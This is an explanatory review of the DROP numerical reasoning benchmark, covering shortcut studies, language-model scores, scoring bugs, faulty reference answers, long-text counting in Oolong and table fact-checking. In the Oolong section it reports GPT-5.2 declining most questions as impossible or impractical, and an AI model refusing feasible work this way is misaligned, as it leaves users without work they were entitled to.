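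Some of these answers came from learning which answers are common. Gardner and colleagues note that 2 is the most frequent answer to DROP's "How many" questions. Al-Negheimish and colleagues report that the five most common answers are the same in the training and development sets and account for almost 20 percent of the data. Given only the first two words of each question, NeRd exactly matched 17.8 percent of answers that were among the ten most common and 4.2 percent of the rest. With five words, the figures were 30.8 and 22.2 percent, so common answers explain less of the score when the model is given more of the question.

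Answer frequency alone is a weak shortcut, since drawing answers at random in proportion to their frequency in the training set gives an exact match score of 2.5 percent. The models also guessed from the numbers in the passage, and did better when it had fewer. Given three words of the question, NeRd scored 22.6 F1 on passages with at most 12 numbers and 11.0 on passages with more than 23.

### Answers without the passage

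Al-Negheimish and colleagues then kept the questions intact but replaced each passage with a random one from the same set of questions, with the words "This is a sentence", or with one fixed passage from DROP's test set. A correct answer under these conditions cannot come from reading the relevant passage, so this test is easier to interpret than shuffling.

Overall F1 fell to between 8 and 17, and most of the correct answers were to comparison questions. The next table shows how many of the 998 comparison questions each model answered correctly with the right passage, and what share of those it still answered correctly without it.

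| Model | Correct with the right passage | Still correct, random passage | Still correct, "This is a sentence" | Still correct, fixed passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 635 | 97.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| NeRd | 758 | 72.0% | 72.4% | 71.6% |
| TASE | 829 | 63.1% | 59.8% | 55.6% |
| MTMSN | 728 | 56.2% | did not run | 58.2% |
| GenBERT | 704 | 56.7% | 24.9% | 36.9% |
| NumNet+ | 807 | 22.2% | 16.5% | 27.5% |

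Many comparison questions name two options, so a model that guessed between them after the passage was replaced would keep about half of its correct answers. MTMSN kept 56 to 58 percent, which is close to that rate and does not show that the model ignored the passage when it had the right one. Guessing cannot explain why NAQANet kept 95 to 98 percent. If the passage had influenced its choices, replacing it should have changed many of them.

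NumNet+ kept only 16 to 28 percent, so it must often have given an answer that was neither of the two options. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest this is because its graph is built from the numbers in the passage. TASE has no such graph and kept more than twice as many answers, which fits their explanation, but the two models also differ in other ways.

NAQANet could choose correctly without the passage for at least two reasons. One is the wording of the questions, since Ran and colleagues had found that the first option named was the right answer too often. The other is general knowledge. For example, anyone can say that a county has more people than households without seeing the census figures. A model that answers this way has not made a mistake, but the question does not test reading.

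These results show that NAQANet's correct answers to comparison questions hardly depended on the passage, so its 89.0 F1 on either-or comparisons is not evidence that it compared the numbers. The two studies selected their comparison questions differently, but both drew them from DROP's development set. On the other comparison questions, which did not offer two options to choose from, NAQANet scored only 49.8.

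The findings on superlatives are not affected. A question about the longest field goal, for example, does not give its length, so a model has to get it from the passage. Changing only the sizes of the numbers also reduced NAQANet's score on superlatives from 67.7 to 32.0, so the model cannot have been ignoring them. NAQANet had probably learned to order numbers to some extent, but only within a familiar range.

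### Contrast sets

Taking information away shows whether a model can do without it. Gardner and colleagues instead made small changes that usually alter the correct answer. They call a group of such variations on one test question a contrast set. For DROP, three researchers spent about 16 hours writing 947 new questions in 623 sets, using three kinds of change:

- They added steps, especially to questions on history and census passages.
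- They reversed part of the meaning, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest", or "How many countries" to "Which countries".
- They reordered events by swapping the events in the question, swapping them in the passage, or exchanging their dates.

MTMSN scored 79.9 F1 on the original test questions and 54.2 on the new ones. Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every question right, including the original. For DROP, they counted an answer as right if its F1 was above 0.8. MTMSN's consistency was 39.0 percent.

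In a sample of 100 new questions, MTMSN scored 67.5 on those with added steps, 53.2 on those with reversed meanings and 47.3 on those with reordered events. Extra steps make a question harder, which might explain part of the fall in scores, but MTMSN did best on those questions. A person would find most reordered questions no harder than the originals.

Many of DROP's history questions ask which of two events happened first, and the passage usually mentions the events in the order they happened, so a model can pick the first one mentioned without looking at the dates. Reordering removes this shortcut. MTMSN's score of 47.3 on reordered questions is about what guessing between two events would give, although only 25 of the 100 questions were of this kind.

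Gardner and colleagues tested people on the contrast sets for four other datasets, where human scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points. They did not test people on DROP's contrast set, so we don't know how much of MTMSN's 25.7-point fall comes from added difficulty. They also point out that contrast sets can only reveal failures. A model that passed would not necessarily have learned the skill, because the sets cover only a few of the possible changes.

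Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021) automated the process in *Break, Perturb, Build*. Their software breaks a question into steps, changes or removes one, and writes a new question from the result. For example, it can turn a question about how many more people speak Hindi than Kannada into one about how many speak either language. To get the new answer, it finds two numbers in the passage whose difference is the old answer and adds them. If several pairs have that difference, it discards the question, because any of them could be the right pair.

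This produced 61,231 new questions from DROP, and crowdworkers judged 85 percent of a sample to be valid. On the new questions from DROP and two other datasets, leading models scored 13 to 36 F1 points lower than on the originals, with consistency below 40 percent. One model, TASE, often failed on the intermediate steps of DROP questions. Some of the decline has other causes, since some questions were faulty and many required a yes-or-no answer, which DROP's questions never do.

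### Goals that almost happened

Finding the right numbers also means leaving out events that did not happen. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) tested this with computer-generated reports of soccer matches. In one report, Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins scored from 23 metres. The question is who scored the farthest goal, and the answer is Daniel. If the report is changed to say that Daniel "almost curled in" the goal, the answer becomes Collins.

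A model might get the altered report wrong simply because it has never seen reports like these. Schlegel and colleagues therefore wrote a third version of each report, the control, which leaves out Daniel's sentence. They considered only the reports for which a model answered both the original and the control correctly, and measured how often it also got the altered version right:

DICE = reports correct in all three versions / reports correct in the original and control versions

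Researchers trained twelve model designs on four datasets, including the DROP questions whose answers are single spans from the passage. The models trained on DROP had an average DICE score of 20 percent, and the best reached 40 percent. One version of RoBERTa scored 82.8 F1 on these DROP questions but had a DICE score of only 20 percent. People answered 87 percent of the altered reports correctly.

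Across all four training datasets, 82 percent of the errors repeated the answer to the original report, so the models had mostly ignored words such as "almost". Models could learn to account for these words, since a small version of BERT scored 98 percent after training on similar reports, although it probably also learned some regularities of the generated text. The four training datasets rarely required this. Schlegel and colleagues examined 647 of their questions in which such a word appeared near the answer, and the word affected which answer was correct in only one.

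None of the questions in this test came from DROP, and the models could only copy spans, so the results don't measure arithmetic. But a model that ignores "almost" would probably include missed kicks when counting or comparing field goals.

### Newer models and edited passages

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested newer language models on edits that people had made to Wikipedia for their own reasons. They searched its editing history for other versions of the passages in several benchmarks and asked the same questions about the edited text. On DROP, thirteen open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) lost an average of 22.2 percent of their original score, the largest fall on any of the seven datasets compared. The next largest was 12.7 percent. On DROP, the smallest model lost 43.2 percent and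 the largest lost 14.7 percent.

Wu and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that edits seriously impair discrete reasoning, but their method does not suit DROP well. They kept a question only if its reference answer still appeared in the edited passage. This excludes many questions that require calculation, since their answers are often not in the text. It can also keep questions whose reference answers the edit has made wrong. Suppose a question asks for the difference between the longest and shortest field goals, which are 51 and 28 yards, and an editor corrects the 51 to 52. The answer is now 24, but if "23" appears anywhere in the passage, the question stays in the test with 23 as its reference answer, and a model that subtracts correctly is marked wrong.

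The researchers had people check whether questions could still be answered after the edits, but only for SQuAD, where 86 percent of a sample of 210 apparent failures were valid. They also told the models to give only the answer, so the models could not write out their calculations. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well even these small models reason, and it does not cover the strongest models of the time.

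Tests on maths problems compare weaker and stronger models more clearly. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) added irrelevant sentences to the problems and found that sentences containing numbers lowered scores more than sentences without them. Most open models lost close to 10 percent or more, and the worst lost 16 percent, while four commercial models lost only a little. Irrelevant numbers thus affected stronger models less, but still lowered their scores more than irrelevant words did.

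## Large language models on DROP, 2020 to 2026

The specialised models all learned from DROP's 77,409 training questions. From 2020, researchers also tested large language models on DROP. These models learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and can then attempt a new task set out in the prompt, the text they are given to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 36.5 F1 in 2020, not much better than BERT. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 92.2 in January 2025, although, like GPT-3, it had no component designed for numbers.

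### Examples in the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3 and tested it with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by the question, and the model's weights stay the same. GPT-3 scored 23.6 on DROP with no examples, 34.3 with one and 36.5 with several. BERT had scored 32.7 after training on DROP, and the best trained system by then had reached 89.1.

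OpenAI also tested GPT-3 on arithmetic problems with no passage to read, 2,000 of each kind. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right and 80.2 percent of three-digit additions, but only about a quarter of four-digit additions and subtractions and a tenth of five-digit ones. Many of its errors came from failing to carry a 1. GPT-3 could therefore do most of the arithmetic in DROP's football questions, where the numbers are usually small, and probably lost most of its points there by choosing the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. On a census question that required subtracting 48,341 Europeans from 55,893 Chinese nationals in Bangkok, it would have failed about nine times in ten even after choosing the right numbers.

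Three years later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's score as 80.9 with three examples, against 64.1 for GPT-3.5 and 70.8 for Google's PaLM with one example. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with the best specially trained systems on seven benchmarks, and DROP was the only one where GPT-4 came second. A version of QDGAT, the model that links numbers to people and places in a graph, came first with 88.4.

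### Writing out the steps

In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include the working as well as the answer, so the model writes out its own working before it answers. OpenAI used this method to test GPT-4 on school maths problems but did not report using it for DROP.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested how much chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its working, helps on DROP's numerical questions. It also introduced least-to-most prompting, in which the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. In one sample problem, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the model must find how many they have together. The chain-of-thought solution immediately calculates that Anna has 7 apples and then that the total is 12. The least-to-most solution begins by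 listing two questions, how many apples Anna has and how many they have together.

The model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, and the scores are the percentage of answers it got right.

| Prompt | Football passages | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.8 | 43.9 |
| Examples with answers only | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Chain of thought | 59.6 | 74.8 |
| Least-to-most | 73.4 | 82.5 |

Chain of thought raised the score by 16 points on non-football passages but lowered it by 3 on football passages. Least-to-most prompting raised it on both. On the school maths problems, least-to-most prompting was only 1.5 points better than chain of thought. The researchers suggest that the gain was larger on DROP because most of its questions are easy to split up. That fits the football results, since those questions often have several steps.

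Writing out the steps helps because a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. To answer a question directly, the model has to find the numbers, choose the operation and calculate the result before it writes the first digit. If it writes out the steps, it can do a small part of the work at a time and read its earlier results back from the text.

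One DROP passage describes a game that the Chicago Bears led 12–7 at halftime against the Cincinnati Bengals. The Bears then scored three touchdowns, which took the score to 19–7, 26–7 and 33–7. The question is how many points the teams scored in the second half. A model could write these steps:

1. The first touchdown added 19 − 12 = 7 points.
2. The second added 26 − 19 = 7 points.
3. The third added 33 − 26 = 7 points.
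4. The Bengals stayed on 7, so they added 0.
5. The total is 7 + 7 + 7 + 0 = 21.

It could also write a short program and let a computer run it:

```
halftime = 12 + 7
final = 33 + 7
print(final - halftime)
```

The computer subtracts 19 from 40 and prints 21. The arithmetic is sure to be right, but the model still has to pick the four scores from the passage, as NAQANet had to pick numbers for its calculator. To count field goals, the model can number them as it lists them, or put them in a list and have the program return the list's length. Either way, a reader can check which kicks the model included, which was impossible when NAQANet chose a count from ten labels.

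Neither method guarantees a correct answer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, put the question about the Bears to 24 models and printed wrong answers from five of them, all told to think step by step: 18, 19, 20, 24 and 33. Three touchdowns are worth 18 without the extra points, and 33 is the Bears' final score, so these two mistakes probably came from misreading the passage. Models also made arithmetic mistakes. On a separate test of counting objects, GPT-4o correctly listed nine quantities of vegetables as 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 but gave the total as 15 instead of 14, a mistake that a program would have avoided.

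*Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (2022) provides one small measurement of how much a calculator helps on DROP. Its system had a language model ask and answer one simple question at a time, with a calculator for the arithmetic. When the language model did the arithmetic itself, F1 fell by only 1.5 points. The complete system scored just 30.6 on the test questions, so most of its errors must have come from something other than arithmetic.

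### How a correct answer scored zero

When Hugging Face added DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, the great majority of the models scored below 10 F1. Only a few of the models that did well on the leaderboard's other tests also did well on DROP, though all of them should have. Two faults in the test code caused the low scores.

The first fault concerned line breaks. The prompt contained several solved examples, each with a passage, a question and an answer, with a blank line between examples. A model that has picked up this pattern gives its answer and then invents another passage. In one case, the correct answer was 10, and the model wrote "10⏎⏎Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360", where ⏎ stands for a line break. The scoring code then cleaned up this output and the reference answer in the same way.

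| Step | Start of the model's output | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Split at spaces and hyphens | 10⏎⏎Passage: | 10 |
| Remove punctuation | 10⏎⏎Passage | 10 |
| Rewrite numerals as decimals | 10⏎⏎Passage | 10.0 |
| Remove articles and extra white space | 10 passage | 10.0 |

The code split the text at spaces but not at line breaks, so it treated "10⏎⏎Passage" as one word and could not convert it to a decimal, while the reference became "10.0". The last step separated "10" from "passage", but by then the conversion step had passed. The two sets of words had nothing in common, because "10" and "10.0" are different strings, so exact match and F1 were both 0. If the model had put a space after the 10, the code would have converted it correctly.

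Even then, the model would have lost most of its points because of the invented passage. The reference has one word and the output has at least seven, so precision could be at most 1/7 and F1 at most 0.25.

The second fault was that the code stopped each model as soon as it produced a full stop, which is also the decimal point. If a model began to answer "12.25", the code cut it off after "12", and the scorer compared 12.0 with 12.25 and gave zero. A team from Zeno, a tool for inspecting model outputs, examined five models and found that none had got a single decimal answer right.

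The same rule also allowed the invented passages. Generation ended only at a full stop, so a model that had answered with a whole number could keep writing until the end of its next sentence. Better models followed the format of the prompt more closely, so they were more likely to continue this way. Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B scored lower than expected for this reason, whereas Yi-34B and Tigerbot-70B scored in line with their other results.

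Hugging Face cut each saved answer at its first line break and rescored it. DROP scores then correlated with the models' other scores, as they should have from the start. But this could not restore the missing digits of decimals. In about 10 percent of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the code had cut off the model's answer after a correct beginning. Many other answers ended in a number that might have been incomplete. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples, after an update that had already taken eight years of GPU time.

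Running DROP again also required new scoring code. The test code, from the research group EleutherAI, closely followed DROP's official scoring code, which had worked for models such as BiDAF and NAQANet that output only an answer. Hugging Face therefore removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote a version suited to language models.

The leaderboard's scores varied for other reasons too. In *drop score unreproducable in local server*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user reported that one model's F1 fell from 20.6 to 14.6 when it processed eight questions at once instead of two. The leaderboard processed questions one at a time.

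Similar faults may explain other low scores from the period. *GPT-Fathom* (2023) tested more than a dozen models on DROP, using the same three-example setup for each, and reported scores from 2.5 to 78.9. Three of the models scored between 10 and 12 but solved more than half of a set of school maths problems. A model that can solve those problems should be able to subtract the length of one field goal from another, so these three may have lost more points through the format of their answers than through faulty reasoning.

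### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives DeepSeek-V3 a score of 91.6 with three examples in the prompt, above QDGAT's 88.4. DeepSeek tested rival models the same way, using prompts from simple-evals, a set of test programs published by OpenAI. The report groups DROP with tests of long documents, although DROP's passages are short.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before it answers. The extra reasoning improved results much more in competition mathematics than on DROP. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 39.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3. On DROP, R1 scored 92.2 and V3 scored 91.6.

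*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the newest of these results. It compares three base models, which have finished pre-training but have not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. DeepSeek ran all three with the same settings. The last two rows below are tests of factual knowledge and of understanding long documents.

| Test | V3.2 base | V4-Flash base | V4-Pro base |
|---|---|---|---|
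| Parameters, in billions | 671 | 284 | 1,600 |
| DROP F1, one example | 88.2 | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| LongBench v2 | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

DROP scores no longer distinguish between strong models. V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4-Flash and scores 25 points higher on factual questions, but it leads by only 0.1 points on DROP. DeepSeek treats any gap of up to 0.3 points as a tie.

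The next table puts these scores beside the earlier ones.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | DROP F1 | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Several | 36.5 | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 64.1 | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| GPT-4, base model | 3 | 80.9 | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 83.7 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 88.3 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
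| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 88.7 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 91.6 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| OpenAI o1 | 3 | 90.2 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 92.2 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, base model | 1 | 88.7 | *DeepSeek-V4* |

Scores from different reports are not comparable, because the prompts, the questions and the scoring all vary. For example, V4-Pro scored 88.7 as a base model with one example in the prompt, while V3 scored 91.6 as an instruction-tuned model with three. DeepSeek also took o1's score from OpenAI's figures instead of running the model, so R1's two-point lead over o1 is weak evidence that R1 is better.

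*Think in Sentences* (2026) inserted a marker between the sentences of a prompt and reported a 12.5 percent gain on DROP for Qwen2-7B, a small model. Larger models gained less. Some researchers use only part of the benchmark. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) kept the 737 of 9,536 development questions that a simple classifier had marked as questions about sorting, counting or time. Scores on that subset are not comparable to scores on the full set, which is mostly arithmetic and span questions.

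### Wrong reference answers

DROP's human score is 96.4, about four points above the best of these models. Models do not get closer partly because some of the reference answers are wrong. Vendrow and colleagues checked this in an audit of fifteen older benchmarks. They wanted "platinum" versions, clean enough that a reliable model could score 100 percent and any remaining errors would be the model's.

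Researchers drew 250 DROP questions at random and gave them to several leading models. Whenever at least one model's answer differed from the reference answer, a researcher read the passage and decided which was right. The researchers corrected six wrong reference answers and removed 41 questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise badly written, which left 209.

In one of the passages, a battle ends on 29 September and three captives are executed on 10 October. DROP gives the number of days between the two events as 12, but the correct answer is 11. Another passage describes a trade fair that ran from 17 to 22 November. DROP's answer for its length is 5 days, the difference between the dates, but a fair that is open on both the first and last day lasts 6.

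Together, the wrong and badly written questions make up 19 percent of the sample. The true share could be higher, because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agreed with the reference answer. Excluding differences of wording, such as "five" for "5", Vendrow and colleagues attribute 77 percent of the models' apparent errors on DROP to these faults.

On the 209 cleaned questions, most models made very few mistakes.

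| Model | Errors in 209 questions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, high reasoning effort | 0 |
| OpenAI o1, medium reasoning effort | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 |
| Mistral Small | 25 |

The table shows that the leading models of January 2025 could answer at least 97 percent of DROP's well-formed questions. Differences of two or three errors could easily be chance in a sample this size, so V3 is not necessarily better than R1.

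Wrong references cannot fully explain the gap between models and people, because Dua and colleagues scored people against references that workers had written in the same way. If 2 or 3 percent of the references are wrong, a person who answers correctly loses those points too. The ambiguous questions probably matter more. The people who took the test had designed it, so they could tell which of two readings a worker was likely to have meant. A language model has to infer this from the prompt alone. It may also lose part of its F1 for a correct answer if it writes a full phrase where the reference has one word.

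A few failures were real, and one was surprisingly consistent. A DROP question asks, "What happened second: Russians blocked Azov or Treaty of Constantinople?" The treaty came second. Nine models, including DeepSeek-R1 and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the blockade, and most of them had just written that it happened first. Vendrow and colleagues generated 50 more questions of this form, each with the two events in both orders. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small got more than 85 percent of them wrong, whereas guessing would have got half wrong. These models put the events in the right order but then named the one that came first. On the 209 cleaned DROP questions, the same three models had error rates of between 3 and 12 percent, so there was little sign of the problem in their ordinary scores.

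### Leaked test questions

Wrong reference answers lower DROP scores, but a language model could score higher by remembering answers it saw in training instead of working them out. DROP's passages come from Wikipedia, and anyone has been able to download its development questions and answers since 2019, so a model trained on web text may have seen them.

OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data for test items by searching for any run of 13 words that appeared in both. The search flagged more than 90 percent of DROP's items. When the researchers inspected the matches, they found that the training data contained the passages but not the questions and answers. GPT-3 could have learned from a passage that a certain county has 79,667 households, but it had not been trained on the DROP question that requires subtracting that number from the population.

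OpenAI found that about 21 percent of a sample of DROP questions overlapped with GPT-4's training data. The model scored 82.5 on the whole sample and 82.8 on the questions without overlap, so it did no better on the questions it might have seen. This is fairly good evidence that the overlap did not raise GPT-4's score, although the two groups of questions could differ in difficulty.

DeepSeek removed training text that shared any ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution. It acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases, so results on benchmarks from before 2024 may be too high. A forum post that rewords a DROP question, for example, would pass the filter.

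The audit offers some indirect evidence against large-scale memorisation. A model that had memorised DROP's answers would also reproduce the wrong ones, such as 12 days for the time between 29 September and 10 October. Vendrow and colleagues found the faulty references because models' answers differed from them. Models may still have memorised some of the answers, and no one has published a comparable check for the newest models. Writing new questions on new passages and checking whether scores fall would settle the matter.

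### Counting over much longer texts

In DROP, a model must count a handful of events in a passage of about 200 words. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests the same skill on texts that can be thousands of times longer. Most models scored below 50 percent on texts of 128,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words.

The benchmark has two parts. Oolong-synth is built from short items such as text messages or reviews, each with a date and a user number. The model must sort the items into categories, then answer a question about the totals, such as which category is most common or how many items a category contains. Harder questions ask about particular users, or about changes before and after a date. The texts range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Bertsch and colleagues chose items that are easy to classify one by one, and removed those that two weaker models both got wrong, so the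 difficulty should come from the number of items.

Numerical answers earn partial credit:

score = 0.75^|correct answer − model's answer|

If the correct count is 40, Oolong gives an answer of 38 a score of 0.75², or 0.56, and an answer of 30 a score of 0.06. DROP would give both answers zero, so Oolong's scoring is more lenient, and its low results are not due to strict scoring.

At 256,000 tokens, the models failed in several ways. GPT-5 attempted 83 percent of the Oolong-synth questions and got 44.5 percent of those right, or about 37 percent of all the questions. GPT-5.2, a later model, attempted only 32 percent and got 52.8 percent of those right, or about 17 percent of all the questions. It often replied that the task was impossible or impractical. Gemini 3 Pro was the best model on shorter texts, but at this length it ran out of room while reasoning and returned no answer to 45 percent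 of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same on 64 percent.

DeepSeek-R1, which scored 92.2 on DROP, did worse on Oolong-synth than a simple guessing rule. In a sample of 2,400 of its outputs, 56 percent contained no answer. The model typically started labeling every item in turn and reached its limit before finishing. Written steps make counting over one paragraph more reliable, but with thousands of items the steps become too long.

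Bertsch and colleagues ran GPT-5 nano with low and high reasoning effort and found that the higher setting helped only on texts of up to about 64,000 tokens. To test whether the models were misclassifying items, they also printed the correct category beside each one. This raised scores by 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty was in finding the relevant items and counting them.

The models tested here already have successors, which may do considerably better. *DeepSeek-V4*, for instance, makes comparisons with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 was more accurate than GPT-5 on the questions it did attempt, and refusing or running out of room is easier to fix than an inability to count.

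Most of Oolong-synth would be easy for a program that passed the items to a language model one at a time, stored the categories and counted them. Bertsch and colleagues accept that this should work, but argue that people usually paste in a whole document and ask their question without setting up such a procedure.

Oolong-real, the second part, is much harder to divide up. It uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, and these records supply the reference answers. One question asks how many cantrips, a type of simple spell, the players cast. As with DROP's field goals, the model has to recognise each event however the speakers describe it. It must also count each spell only once, even if the speakers discuss it for several minutes or return to it much later. *Deep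 Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) reports that this part has 6,072 questions, but tests its own system on about 500 of them, so its results are not directly comparable with those for the full set.

On single episodes, which average 55,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 58.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.6. Giving the models a list of the game's spells or types of dice roll raised these scores by only about three points, so the models were not failing for lack of information about the game.

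Bertsch and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a search tool and let it run code, with up to five rounds of searching. Its score fell by 16 points on one episode and by 18 on two. The code could add up whatever the search returned, but a search for "cantrip" misses a spell that a player mentions only by name.

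## Checking claims against numbers in tables

Judging a claim against a table is difficult because the system must work out which figures the claim is about and how closely they have to match it. In 2019, the best models correctly judged about 65 percent of claims about Wikipedia tables, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In 2026 tests on company accounts, some models did the arithmetic correctly and still reached the wrong verdict.

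### One claim, step by step

Suppose the claim is "Unemployment halved between 2010 and 2019", and the evidence is this table for an invented country.

| Year | Labour force (thousands) | Unemployed (thousands) | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5,000 | 500 | 10.0% |
| 2015 | 5,200 | 364 | 7.0% |
| 2019 | 5,500 | 286 | 5.2% |
| 2020 | 5,400 | 432 | 8.0% |

Checking the claim takes six steps:

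1. Find the figures. Two columns measure unemployment: the number of unemployed people and the unemployment rate.
2. Match the period, unit and denominator. The claim is about 2010 and 2019. People who talk about unemployment usually mean the rate, whose denominator is the labour force, so the figures are 10.0 and 5.2 percent.
3. Choose the operation. "Halved" describes a proportion, so the system has to divide the fall by the starting value. Subtraction alone gives 4.8 percentage points, which doesn't settle the matter.
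4. Compute the result: (10.0 − 5.2) / 10.0 = 0.48, a fall of 48 percent.
5. Compare the result with the claim, within a fair tolerance. An exact halving is a fall of 50 percent. Rounding in the table cannot explain the difference, since the unrounded rates would give a fall of between 47.2 and 48.8 percent. But people often use "halved" loosely, and a tolerance of 45 to 55 percent would accept 48.
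6. Give a verdict. With that tolerance, the table supports the claim.

A different choice at almost any step reverses the verdict. A system will reject the claim if it reads the 2020 row by mistake, requires exactly 50 percent, or uses the column for the number of unemployed people, which fell by only 42.8 percent. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) lists time spans, units and denominators as the context that makes numerical claims hard to check.

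DROP tests only some of these steps.

| Step | Does DROP test it? |
|---|---|
| Find the figures | Yes, within one short passage |
| Match period, unit and denominator | Partly, but questions with numerical answers name the unit |
| Choose the operation | Yes, mostly counting, comparing, adding and subtracting |
| Compute | Yes |
| Compare within a tolerance | No, a numerical answer must match exactly |
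| Give a verdict | No |

DROP also supplies the passage, so a system never has to search for evidence or recognise that the evidence is insufficient.

### How errors multiply

A system can be fairly reliable at every step and still make many mistakes overall. Suppose it gets the six steps right with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.98, which are invented figures. If errors at different steps are independent, the probability of getting them all right is the product:

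0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.75

One check in four therefore contains a mistake, even though each step is at least 90 percent reliable. If a claim involves two such comparisons, the probability of checking both without a mistake is 0.75², or about 0.56.

Steps are independent if a mistake at one doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real errors often cluster: a table with confusing headings, for example, makes it harder both to find the figures and to match their units. When errors fall on the same claims, more claims are checked without any mistakes. With the probabilities above, the share of checks with no mistakes could range from 72 percent, if no two errors fell on the same claim, to 90 percent, if every other error fell on a claim where the system had already matched the figures wrongly.

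The share of correct verdicts can be higher still, because a faulty check may give the right verdict by luck, perhaps half the time when there are only two possible verdicts. The system would then be right on about 0.75 + 0.25/2, or 87.5 percent, of claims, and a reader couldn't tell from the verdicts which checks were sound.

### TabFact

*TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the first systems for checking claims against tables. It released 118,275 statements about 16,573 Wikipedia tables, with each statement labelled as supported or refuted. Crowdworkers earned $0.45 for writing five simple statements, each about a single row, or $0.75 for five complex ones that involved several rows and operations such as counting, averaging or finding a maximum.

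All the statements they wrote at this stage were true. Workers then rewrote them into false ones of similar length and style, and were not allowed simply to add "not". For example, one false statement about a table of California's candidates for the House of Representatives is that John E. Moss and George Paul Miller were both re-elected. Moss was re-elected, but Miller lost his party's nomination, which makes the whole statement false. A version of BERT that saw only the statements, without the tables, scored 50.5 percent, so the rewriting left few clues in the wording.

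Chen and colleagues built two systems. Table-BERT turns the table into sentences such as "row one's game is 51; the date is February" and uses BERT to predict whether they support the statement. The Latent Program Algorithm (LPA) links words in the statement to cells in the table, searches for programs built from about 50 functions, and ranks the candidates with a neural network. It then runs the highest-ranked program on the table, which returns true or false.

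| System | Simple statements | Complex statements | All test statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without the table | 51.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Table-BERT | 79.1% | 58.2% | 65.1% |
| LPA | 78.7% | 58.5% | 65.3% |

On a smaller sample of about 2,000 statements, the two systems scored 68.1 and 68.9 percent, while a majority vote of five people was right 92.1 percent of the time.

LPA followed the correct steps much less often than its score suggests. In a sample of 100 statements, it linked the words to the right cells in 58 percent. When it did, its search found a correct program 51 percent of the time, so a correct program was available for only about 30 percent of statements (0.58 × 0.51). If LPA had judged all of those correctly and guessed on the rest, it would have scored 65 percent (0.30 + 0.70/2), almost exactly its actual score. But it did not always rank the correct program first,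 so some of its wrong programs must have been better than guesses. Chen and colleagues conclude that LPA often gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. This problem of spurious derivations is worse here because a wrong program has an even chance of matching a true-or-false label.

### FEVEROUS

TabFact supplies the right table with every statement, but a fact-checker usually has to find it. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) contains 87,026 claims that a system must check against all of English Wikipedia, with its 95.6 million sentences and 11.8 million tables. The evidence may be sentences, table cells or both. A system scores a point only if its verdict is correct and its evidence, limited to 5 sentences and 25 cells, includes everything needed to justify that verdict.

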